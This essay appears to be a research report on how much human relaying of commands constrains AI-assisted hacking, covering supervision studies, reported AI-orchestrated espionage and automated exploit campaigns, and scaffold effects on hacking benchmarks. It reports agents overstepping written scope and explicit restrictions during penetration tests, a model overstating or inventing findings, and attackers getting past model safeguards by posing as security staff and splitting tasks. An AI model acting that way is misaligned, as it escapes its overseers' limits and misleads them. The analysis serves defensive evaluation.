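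Yan's participants also had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. A penetration tester makes hundreds of decisions, nearly all about harmless actions. Even in the easier setting, people approved about 40% of the actions that nobody had asked for. The actions they approved tended to look helpful. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post about the trip. An out-of-scope scan that looks likely to advance the test may appeal to a tester for the same reason.

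### Skill and confidence

Penetration testers read commands better than most people do, so they should catch more problems. Skill helped in a related task in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), where 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automatic checks missed. Beginners found and fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

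Overall, the participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at four or five out of five. A tester's assurance that a run stayed within bounds is therefore poor evidence that it did. A log of the network traffic would be better evidence.

Frequent typing was not a sign that people were resolving defects either. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without touching the keyboard, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A person who relays commands is always busy, and that activity can look like supervision.

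Visible failures made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is unreliable because it comes from only six people, but a quick return to trust would be a serious problem in an eight-hour attack.

Even experts tend to follow a machine's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When a later suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The radiologists could at least check the suggestions against the mammogram, while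 a tester who knows the target only through the output of the model's commands has less independent information to check against.

Declining a command also takes more effort than running it with one keystroke, because the person has to explain why, wait for an alternative and judge that too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work.

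### Habits outside the laboratory

Real projects test motivation better because people have to live with the results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing an agent's code carefully evidently doesn't make people careful about approving its actions.

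Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. All of these data are self-reported.

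Developers who habitually inspected the exact changes to their code, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check, which again suggests that the quality of the information matters.

Reviewers also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that ran the penetration test, compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the rate for human-written code fell. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments as their queues grew, which fits habit and overwork better than improvement in the agents, though better agents could explain some of the rise.

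### Fifteen of twenty testers left the scope

The controlled penetration test shows how these tendencies can affect actual security work. Yu and colleagues gave everyone the same written scope and counted each testing action against systems outside it as overreach. A scan of an entire out-of-scope network counted as one action, however many machines it reached.

| | People without a model | People with the agent | Agent alone |
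|---|---|---|---|
| Participants or runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| With at least one out-of-scope action | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 8 | 505 | 73 |
| Median per participant | 0 | 5.5 | – |

The total of 505 out-of-scope actions overstates how badly the typical person did. Four people made 87.1% of them, between 85 and 133 each, while the other 11 who left the scope made between one and 11 each. Even without those four people and their matched partners, 11 of the remaining 16 assisted people left the scope, compared with two of 16 unassisted people.

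The assisted group's greater activity explains only part of the difference in out-of-scope actions. The group produced about 2.7 times as many valid findings, and far more of its members got into the internal networks, where there were more out-of-scope systems to reach by accident. But it took 63 times as many out-of-scope actions, or about eight times as many without the four extreme cases. The agent alone took 73 out-of-scope actions without ever getting into the internal networks.

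A person's presence clearly did not keep the agent within scope, but it may have helped, since 16 of the 20 assisted people recorded fewer out-of-scope actions than the agent did alone. This is weak evidence because the agent ran alone only once. Even if people made no difference, that run would rank among the top five of the 21 results for out-of-scope actions about 24% of the time (5 ÷ 21).

The records show several ways in which control failed:

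- One participant asked the model to test the connection to two authorised networks. The model discovered another network, which was out of scope, and tested it without asking.
- Another participant explicitly restricted testing to the authorised networks, and the model began testing elsewhere anyway.
- In a third run, the model refused to test networks outside the written scope, but out-of-scope actions occurred later in the same run.
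- A fourth participant picked an option from a list that the model had proposed. The option involved an out-of-scope network, and the model treated the choice as permission. It later recognised that the network was missing from the original scope but carried on because the participant had approved it.

In the first two cases, the person never had a chance to refuse the particular action. The agent could take many actions after one instruction. Its traces contain 106,593 log records, or about 94 for every human intervention, although not every record is an action. A human relay would have had to run each command, so this study may understate what a relay could catch.

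A relay might not have helped in the fourth case, because the person was asked and said yes. Almost half of all interventions steered the model and 17.1% approved something, which suggests that this weakness is general. People constrained the model in 39.1% of the interventions they made on their own initiative. When they were responding to a request from the model, they constrained it in only 6.7% and approved something in 26.7%. The model may mostly have asked about reasonable steps, but a safeguard that depends on the model asking first would rely on the kind of exchange in which these people constrained it least.

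A refusal may also rule out less than the person intends. A tester who declines a scan of a forbidden network may mean that nobody should touch that network, while the model looks for another way in. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out an entire approach.

The CTF players could refuse any command but had no realistic scope to protect, while the penetration testers, who did have a scope, didn't see every command. An evaluator could give a relay both a scope and the chance to refuse each command, then plant a few out-of-scope commands among the model's genuine suggestions and count how many the relay refuses. Some of the planted commands should come near the end of a long session.

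### Enforcing the scope in the network

Yu and colleagues conclude that systems should enforce the scope themselves instead of relying on written instructions or human supervision. They propose checking each of the agent's actions against a list of authorised targets and restricting network access with a proxy or gateway, a computer that all traffic has to pass through.

Before the test, somebody enters the authorised addresses into the gateway. If the model then proposes scanning another network and the tester approves, the gateway drops the traffic and the scan finds nothing. The result is the same if the tester was tired, misunderstood the command or chose the wrong item from a list, and whether software or a person ran the command.

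A gateway is harder to evade than a check on the text of a command. A script can hide its target from a person or a program that reads only the command, but its traffic still has to go to an address. Used together, the text check could give an early warning and the gateway could stop what the check misses.

Yu and colleagues did not test this proposal, and it has some gaps. Once an attack takes over a machine inside the client's network, that machine may be able to reach others without going through the tester's gateway, so the client also needs controls inside the network. An address list can't prevent damage to an authorised target, such as deleting a database that the tester was only meant to inspect. Someone also has to keep the restrictions up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because each new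 capability needs configuring.

These controls matter just as much without a person in between, since some direct-execution tests in 2026 caused incidents outside their test environments.

If the network enforced the scope, people could concentrate on fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety, but they show that people do object when they have something substantial to judge. A tester could approve a plan that names the machines and the possible damage, then check again before any step that might take an authorised system out of service.

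None of this restrains attackers, who control their own machines and can leave out the gateway. Only the model's refusals, the developer's control over access or the target's defences can restrain them.

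## Does the time a person adds limit real attacks?

An attacker has little reason to refuse a useful command, but running each one by hand still adds time. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds when the model executes it directly and 30 seconds when a person relays it, and that the person works eight hours a day. These figures are illustrative, but 30 seconds is realistic, since the CTF players took a median of 23 seconds to return a command's output.

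| Setup | Steps in eight hours | Steps in a full day |
|---|---|---|
| One person relaying | 960 | 960 |
| One agent | 2,880 | 8,640 |
| Ten agents in parallel | 28,800 | 86,400 |

A single agent is three times as fast as the relay during working hours, and ten agents are 30 times as fast. Over a full day the ratios rise to nine and 90, because the agents keep running while the person sleeps.

The person can narrow the gap a little by relaying for a second conversation while the first model is busy. If 20 of the 30 seconds are the person's own work, one person can complete at most one step every 20 seconds, or 1,440 in eight hours. Matching ten agents running for a day would then take 60 eight-hour shifts.

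More steps don't guarantee a successful attack. Claude Opus 5 used up its allowance three times on the practice target Enigma without getting in, and running ten agents doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Extra steps help most when the attacker can use them on different targets.

### When a delay protects the target

Suppose an attack takes 300 steps, counted from the first one that defenders could notice. It takes 50 minutes at 10 seconds per step, or 150 minutes if a human relay slows each step to 30 seconds. Defenders who need two hours to notice the attack and shut it out would stop only the slower one. They would stop both if they needed 20 minutes, and neither if they needed a day. The delay only matters when the response time falls between 50 and 150 minutes, so it doesn't help an organisation that isn't monitoring its network.

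Delay also protects targets when one operator has to attack many of them. With ten targets of 300 steps each, ten agents finish in 50 minutes, while one human relay needs 25 hours, or more than three working days. By then some owners may have fixed the weakness, or the first victim may have warned the others.

A patient attacker with a single valuable target loses much less from the delay. A spy agency that wants one ministry's email can usually wait another 100 minutes or another month. The attacker can also do part of the work offline by studying a copy of the target's software and testing an exploit on a private machine. The target's defenders can't detect this work, so a slow relay at this stage gives them no extra chance to respond.

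Working slowly may even help an attacker stay hidden. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*, quotes Google's threat researchers as saying current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". The traffic and code these frameworks leave behind make them easier to catch.

### About 30 targets and a few decisions for each

Real attackers had started handing execution to software by 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

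Nobody had to copy commands into a terminal. The operators had connected Claude Code to remote machines and open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. The model mapped networks, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. In its summary of the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, which here seems to mean the attack on one target. They decided:

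- which organisation to attack
- whether to move from reconnaissance to an actual break-in
- whether to use stolen credentials to go further into the network
- which data to take out and keep

Anthropic gave times for two parts of the attack.

| Part of the attack | Model's work | Person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

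At the midpoints of these ranges, the person supplied about 4% of the working time for the break-in and 5% for the data extraction. Anthropic's headline estimate of the human share is higher, at 10 to 20% of the total effort, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The timed examples leave out preparation, which could explain the difference.

Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic originally put the rate at thousands per second in the summary, but corrected this the next day.) The request rate is good evidence that no person was relaying the commands, since even two requests per second is 57,600 in eight hours, 60 times the relay's 960.

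The request rate is much weaker evidence for the percentage, because hacking has no natural unit of work. Choosing the target is one decision, while a scan can generate a thousand requests. A person who contributes 1% of the actions may have made all the choices that determined the attack's purpose.

Besides giving permission, the operators had to check Claude's results before relying on them. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

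In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude listed the systems it had found, then waited for a person to review the list before testing them. He said the hardest part was building the framework around Claude, which people did in advance. He estimated that the attack would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

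The attackers' schedule suggests that people still set the pace to some extent. According to Klein, the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off. The agents could have kept working overnight, but they would eventually have needed a decision from a person. The operators may also have preferred to be at their desks while an attack was running.

### What critics doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other people recognise an attack. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partner organisations, but Beaumont is right that the public cannot check the account. Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. This matters less for the human relay, because a model that runs ordinary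 tools by itself has still replaced the person who would otherwise run them.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, questioned the 80 to 90% figure more directly. She pointed out that outsiders don't know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks standard tools could have done just as well. Network scanning was already highly automated in 2008, so some of the model's share may be work that no person would have done by hand.

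TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than anyone else. Anthropic says the operators got this cooperation by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. That is plausible, but it rests on logs that Anthropic has not published.

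Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic stood to gain from the attention, though it also had to admit that spies had used its product. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, doesn't independently confirm the report because it draws on Anthropic's account.

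### The 2026 attack without approvals

In September 2026, Google still had not observed a fully autonomous attack outside a test, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Google announced one on 16 November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a framework that turned newly published security patches into attacks.

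The framework continuously compared the code of widely used web software before and after each patch, and its models used the difference to identify the flaw that had been fixed. The models then drafted an exploit, which the framework ran automatically. Nobody had to approve the move from finding a weakness to breaking in, whereas that approval had been one of the main human decisions in the 2025 campaign.

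Google's researchers wrote that attackers had automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". This claim is narrower than Otto's description of an attack with no human involvement at any stage. The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's systems, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Otto does not report whether the agent or a person ran these scripts.

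People still had to set up the system and supply the access keys for its commercial models. They presumably also chose the targets, since the data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Markovic reports that a Russian comment in a configuration file described the project as a pilot.

The server held data stolen from victims, but Otto gives no success rate, so it is unclear how well the framework worked. Automatically written exploits often fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and language models had probably written many of them.

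Such failures matter less to an attacker who automatically tries exploits against many websites. Trying an exploit shows whether the model was right that it works. There is no equally simple test of whether a stolen document is secret or valuable. A failed attempt also does the attacker little harm when there are many other websites to try, whereas a spy who alerts a ministry may lose the only target they care about. The 2026 attackers needed less human checking partly because they had chosen a task that was easier to automate.

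They had also chosen a task in which speed matters. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, noted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that a patch is public as soon as its maker releases it but protects only those who have installed it. The number of vulnerable websites falls as their owners install the patch. An attacker who relays commands by hand could still break into some of them, but probably far fewer than an automated attack could.

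### How fast the attacks of 2026 ran

Several attacks in 2026 took hours rather than days. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one that Google's researchers documented, in which the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign to steal credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the attacker stole thousands of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives times for two intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. The last column shows how long each attack would take if every part took three times as long and the person took no breaks.

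| Attack | Reported time | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, building and running the credential campaign | Under 6 hours | Under 18 hours |
| From one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours | About 9 hours |
| Collecting over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours | About 102 hours |

The last column probably overstates the effect of a human relay, because much of an attack is spent running downloads and other programs that take just as long whoever starts them. Still, 102 hours of relaying would fill almost 13 eight-hour working days. That would give defenders far more time to respond, whereas an extra six hours would help only those already watching.

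To prove that an attack finished before defenders could stop it, we would also need to know how long each victim took to notice and respond. For the 2025 espionage campaign, the response of Anthropic, the model's provider, gives a rough comparison. After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its full extent and banned accounts as it found them. A data extraction that took the model two to six hours would have fitted into those ten days even at a third of the speed. However, Anthropic was investigating many targets at once, and a single victim might have reacted sooner.

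Attackers have also automated their response to being detected. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time whenever they exposed an attacker's tools, because people had to write new ones. A human relay would restore some of that delay, but this group had already automated the process.

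Defenders can't use the time that a slow attack leaves to patch a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it, because no patch exists yet. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Otto. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the count alone doesn't show how much.

### How attackers left the relay behind

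Capable attackers could remove the human relay by connecting the model to tools, and many quickly did. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbots to build malware and phishing messages. By September 2025, the espionage group was running an agent that needed only occasional approval. Anthropic found in September 2026 that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what to steal.

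These cases don't show that most malicious users have made the change, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones and can only see what people do with its own models. Someone who pastes commands from a chat window is less likely to appear in a report about new threats.

But connecting the tools has become much easier. The 2025 group had to build its own framework, while attackers in 2026 could download one. Markovic names five that criminals and spies were using, including ARTEX, which its makers intended for authorised penetration tests. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. An attacker still needs a model that will carry out the requests, and a provider can refuse them or ban the account. The exploit_agent framework, however, could also use models on the attackers'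 own machines, where no provider can step in.

Approvals still take time, but far less than relaying does. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 steps and five human decisions of ten minutes each. Relaying the steps at 20 seconds each would take a person about five and a half hours, while the decisions would take 50 minutes. An operator who only made the decisions could supervise nine such attacks in an eight-hour day instead of completing one.

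## How much does the scaffold change a model's measured ability?

A poor scaffold can also hold a model back, so replacing the person with software doesn't guarantee that a test measures everything the model can do. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) ran several penetration-testing systems on 12 vulnerable practice targets. PentestGPT succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its commands and 31% of the time when software did. Among the scaffolds designed to work without a person, PentestAgent succeeded only 3% of the time and VulnBot only 6%.

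All four percentages are consistent with 36 runs per system, in which case PentestGPT would have succeeded 14 times with a person and 11 times without. Chance could easily produce that eight-point difference, and the user can also steer PentestGPT, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of relaying. The gap between the automated systems is much larger.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better prompts, tools, scaffolding or training, or a larger budget. A human relay can cause such a gap, but removing the relay doesn't necessarily close it.

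### The parts that matter

Six features of a test have a clear effect on hacking scores:

- Free use of a terminal. The model can run any command and install missing programs, instead of choosing from a short list of functions.
- Interactive tools. The model can keep a connection open and respond to what comes back. Some attacks on websites also need a browser.
- Memory. A long attack produces more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold has to shorten or drop some of it.
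- Planning. The scaffold may ask for a written plan, have a second copy of the model check each step, or leave the model to organise its own work.
- Token budget. Instead of limiting the amount of text directly, evaluators often set a limit in dollars, steps or minutes.
- Repeated attempts. The model may get a fresh start after a failure.

A human relay provides some of these features even if nobody planned for it, because a person can open a browser or install a program. Replacing the person with a scaffold that has only a few fixed functions can therefore take tools away from the model.

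Memory involves a similar trade-off. The scaffold in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the latest three rounds word for word and has the model summarise everything earlier. The summary saves space but can lose a detail that matters 20 steps later, just as a person can when trimming the output.

### Four scaffolds and three models

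Tang and colleagues ran three Claude models in each of four scaffolds on the 17 challenges of their university CTF. Two of the scaffolds, a proprietary security assistant and the general coding agent Claude Code, let the model type commands directly into a terminal and install tools as needed. Researchers built the other two, the NYU agent and Cybench, specifically for CTFs.

The table shows how many challenges each combination solved. The approximate total costs in brackets come from multiplying the average cost per challenge in each category by the number of challenges.

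| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary assistant | 12 ($95) | 10 ($420) | 3 ($128) |
| Claude Code | 11 ($57) | 8 ($270) | 3 ($9) |
| NYU agent | 7 ($97) | 4 ($389) | 3 ($37) |
| Cybench | 3 ($34) | 2 ($124) | 1 ($6) |

Sonnet 4.5 solved between three and 12 challenges, depending on the scaffold. An evaluator who used only the Cybench scaffold would have credited it with three, the same number the much weaker Haiku solved in each of the other scaffolds.

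Tang and colleagues mainly blame the tools for the difference. The two CTF agents replaced familiar commands with custom functions, or had a fixed set of tools that didn't suit the challenge, such as a network tool that couldn't hold a two-way exchange. Neither agent solved either web challenge with any model, whereas the proprietary assistant solved both with Sonnet. Spending doesn't explain the difference, because the NYU agent spent about as much with Sonnet as the proprietary assistant did and solved five fewer challenges, while Claude Code solved 11 for much less.

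This explanation fits the web challenges well, but the scaffolds also differed in how they planned, so the grid can't separate the effects of tools and planning.

A good scaffold helped Haiku much less. The proprietary assistant's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it ran on Haiku, even though the Haiku runs cost more in total. Tang and colleagues often saw Haiku reread the challenge and restart its investigation, discarding its progress, and most of the extra money went to this repetition.

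### What repeated attempts add

Each combination in the grid had up to three attempts per challenge. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The same model in the same scaffold can look weak or strong depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%, in three attempts and 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, in ten.

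Real attempts aren't fully independent, because the same model with the same tools tends to miss the same things. An average of 20% can also hide large differences between tasks. The table shows three ways to get that average, assuming attempts at the same task are independent.

| Chance of success on each task | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 49% | 89% |
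| 40% on half the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 39% | 50% |
| Certain on one task in five, none on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Actual results fall between these extremes. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave a simple agent running GPT-5 three attempts at each of 30 web challenges, and 45 of the 90 runs succeeded. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 26 challenges at least once. Instead it solved 19, twelve of them on every attempt and seven on only one or two. It failed all three attempts at the other 11.

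The same pattern appears in a larger test in *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), which ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also with GPT-5, twice on 104 web challenges. Codex solved 70 challenges in each run and 81 in at least one of the two. If it had had the same independent chance of solving every challenge, the combined total would have been about 93.

Researchers sometimes also change the conditions between attempts. For Sonnet 4.5, Tang and colleagues raised the spending limit from $3 on the first attempt to $5 on the second and $10 on the third. A success on the third attempt could therefore come from the larger budget as well as from the extra try.

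### General coding agents and engineered designs

Bouchari and colleagues published their re-examination of CTF agents in May 2026, partly to find out whether hand-built designs were better than a general coding agent. The simplest design had one agent, the executor. The second added an evaluator, which could block a step before it ran and ask for a better one. The third also had a planner, which explored the target and wrote a plan for the other two.

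| Setup | Solved at least once in three attempts | Average for one attempt | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 15.0 | 12 |
| With evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 16.7 | 14 |
| With evaluator and planner, GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 17.7 | 16 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | – | 19 (one attempt only) | – |

Claude Code matched the engineered designs at 19 challenges, partly because its score counted one attempt per challenge while theirs counted the best of three. On single attempts it did slightly better than any of them, but it also used a different model, Opus 4.5, which may explain the difference.

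Among the three GPT-5 designs, extra structure made success more reliable but didn't increase the number of challenges solved at least once. It also cut the average cost per challenge from $0.90 to $0.59, though the average run took almost three times as long. An evaluator who allowed three attempts and reported only the best would have concluded the three scaffolds were equally good.

The plan seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent on course. In one failed run without the plan, the executor found a way past a website's filter but didn't use it. It spent its remaining steps searching for the flag in files such as logos and photographs.

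Bouchari and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their argument that the shared limit of 19 challenges suggests fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. Three of the 11 failures were challenges that needed a browser, which none of the agents had. Another needed several simultaneous actions, but the engineered designs could only act one step at a time, and Claude Code, which could act in parallel, didn't work out that it had to. The same simple executor had solved only nine challenges with the older GPT-4.1, so a newer model might well pass 19. The better evidence for a reasoning problem is that the planner failed to identify the weakness in seven of the 30 challenges.

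General coding agents also differ from one another. Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5 in three of them, with the same spending limit of 75 cents per challenge. Codex solved 70 of the 104 challenges in its first run, compared with 57 for OpenCode and 58 for Pi. Codex spent more than twice as much of its allowance as the others, so it may have solved more because it kept trying for longer. Adding security advice to Codex's prompt didn't improve its score.

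Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with the published scores of specialised scaffolds running similar models. The specialised scaffolds could score somewhat higher and sometimes cost less, but repeated Codex runs matched or beat some of them. A developer who reports a high score for a new hacking scaffold should therefore also report the score of a plain coding agent using the same model and number of attempts.

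### Turning plans into network actions

Specialised scaffolds seem to help more on attacks that cross many machines. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 machines each for their paper *Incalmo*, and counted an attack as successful if it reached at least one critical machine or set of data.

In the Incalmo scaffold, the language model picks a high-level task, such as exploring part of the network or trying to gain access to a particular machine. Software written with expert knowledge turns the task into specific actions and carries them out. Other components keep track of what the attack has discovered and which machines it controls, so the model can look these facts up instead of rereading all the earlier output.

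With Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. The best alternative, which gave the same model a terminal and a prompt written with an expert's help, succeeded on three.

Free use of a terminal helped a lot in the university CTF, but it was not enough here. Singer and colleagues examined ten of the networks more closely to find out why the older systems failed. Across those networks, the terminal-based scaffold carried out only 1 to 30% of the necessary tasks correctly, depending on the model. The systems also wasted effort on irrelevant tasks and filled their memory with old output.

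Attacks on the same ten networks also failed when Singer and colleagues typed in the commands that PentestGPT, using GPT-4o, recommended. The attacks therefore needed something more than faithful execution of the model's commands, whether by a person or directly through an ordinary terminal.

It is debatable how much of Incalmo's score is due to the model, because the people who wrote the task software built their own expertise into it, which resembles steering the model in advance. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) object in *Autonomous Adversary* that this kind of design hides whether a model can recover from its own command errors. The objection is fair if the purpose is to measure the model alone, but it matters less for judging what an attacker could do with the model, because Singer and colleagues have published the code. Incalmo's result also covers only known types of vulnerability,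 which its software was already built to exploit.

### When more tokens don't help

Mamun and colleagues tested five models on two attacks that began after a break-in to a Windows network. Each model worked from an expert's list of tasks, from its own list, or with full autonomy, which also required it to explore the network first. They reported only the best of several runs, so the results show what the models could do at their best, not how they typically performed.

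In the simpler attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the expert's plan and completed all nine tasks in 17 minutes, using about 129,000 tokens. With full autonomy, it used 1.25 million tokens over more than three hours and didn't reach its final target. One failed task, obtaining an administrator's credentials, took about 260,000 tokens, twice as many as the entire run with the plan.

Even with the plan, no model completed more than six of the expert's ten tasks in the harder attack. Using more tokens didn't reliably get a model further either. On the simpler attack with full autonomy, GPT-5.1 used 937,000 tokens and completed two of its own ten tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro used 224,000 and completed four of its own 11. A low token limit can cut off an attack that would have succeeded, but a higher limit only helps if the model uses the extra tokens to try something different.

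In September 2026, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues examined the recorded runs of this system in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*. Five language models acted as judges and classified the main problem in each run. In the simpler attack, models given an expert's plan mostly had trouble carrying out the steps, while models that wrote their own plans failed because of those plans. The pattern was roughly reversed in the harder attack, where the judges mostly blamed poor strategy or a failure to recover from setbacks when models had the expert's plan, and badly executed commands when models wrote their own.

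The models had trouble changing their approach in both attacks. For the four models with the most complete records, 92 of 115 judgments were that the model had not meaningfully adapted after a failure. The models often reworded a command or switched tools but kept the assumption that had caused the failure, for example that one user's credentials would work for a different account.

In 124 of 145 judgments, the judges found that the scaffold, or the part that checked each step, had also made matters worse. Sometimes it took the creation of a file or process as proof that a step had worked, so the model continued as if a failed step had succeeded. A human relay who reported "done" without pasting the output could cause the same mistake.

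These numbers are rough because no human experts checked the judges' conclusions, and because Lohrasbi and colleagues selected the best available runs. A larger sample of ordinary failures might have a different mix of causes.

### Three hundred servers and one simple scaffold

Luo and colleagues tested 19 models on 300 practice servers in June 2026, using the same simple scaffold for every model. Each server ran one vulnerable program alongside one or three programs with no known weakness. The models received only the server's address. A server counted as solved if the model gained control of it in at least one of three attempts, each limited to about 40 steps or 40 minutes.

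Even in a fixed scaffold, the model makes a very large difference, with success rates ranging from 10.7% to 69.3%. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability did much better, with correlations of 0.89 on the servers with one secure program and 0.83 on those with three.

The scaffold limited even the best models. Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of failures to inadequate tools and another 42% to the models misusing the tools they had. The models had two scanning programs and Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. The scanners sometimes couldn't identify the vulnerable program, or Metasploit had no exploit for it. Each of the 30 vulnerabilities appears on ten of the 300 servers, so a single missing exploit could lower every model's score by more than three percentage points.

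Luo and colleagues avoided existing coding agents, whose built-in instructions might have helped some models. This makes sense for comparing models, but 69.3% probably underestimates what the best model could do on these servers. An agent with an open terminal and web search might have found or written some of the missing exploits.

The information a model has can matter as much as its tools. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known vulnerabilities when it had their descriptions, but only 7% without them. A scaffold that can look up such descriptions could therefore give very different results from one that can't.

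### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

A better model should need less help from its scaffold, because it can make its own plan, keep its own notes and write the tools it lacks. Dhakal and colleagues found some support for this. The same plain version of Codex, without the extra components of the specialised systems, scored substantially higher when they replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

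In the university CTF, by contrast, the scaffold mattered more for the stronger models. The best scaffold solved nine more challenges than the worst with Sonnet 4.5 and eight more with Opus 4.1, but only two more with Haiku 3.5, which couldn't make much use of better tools.

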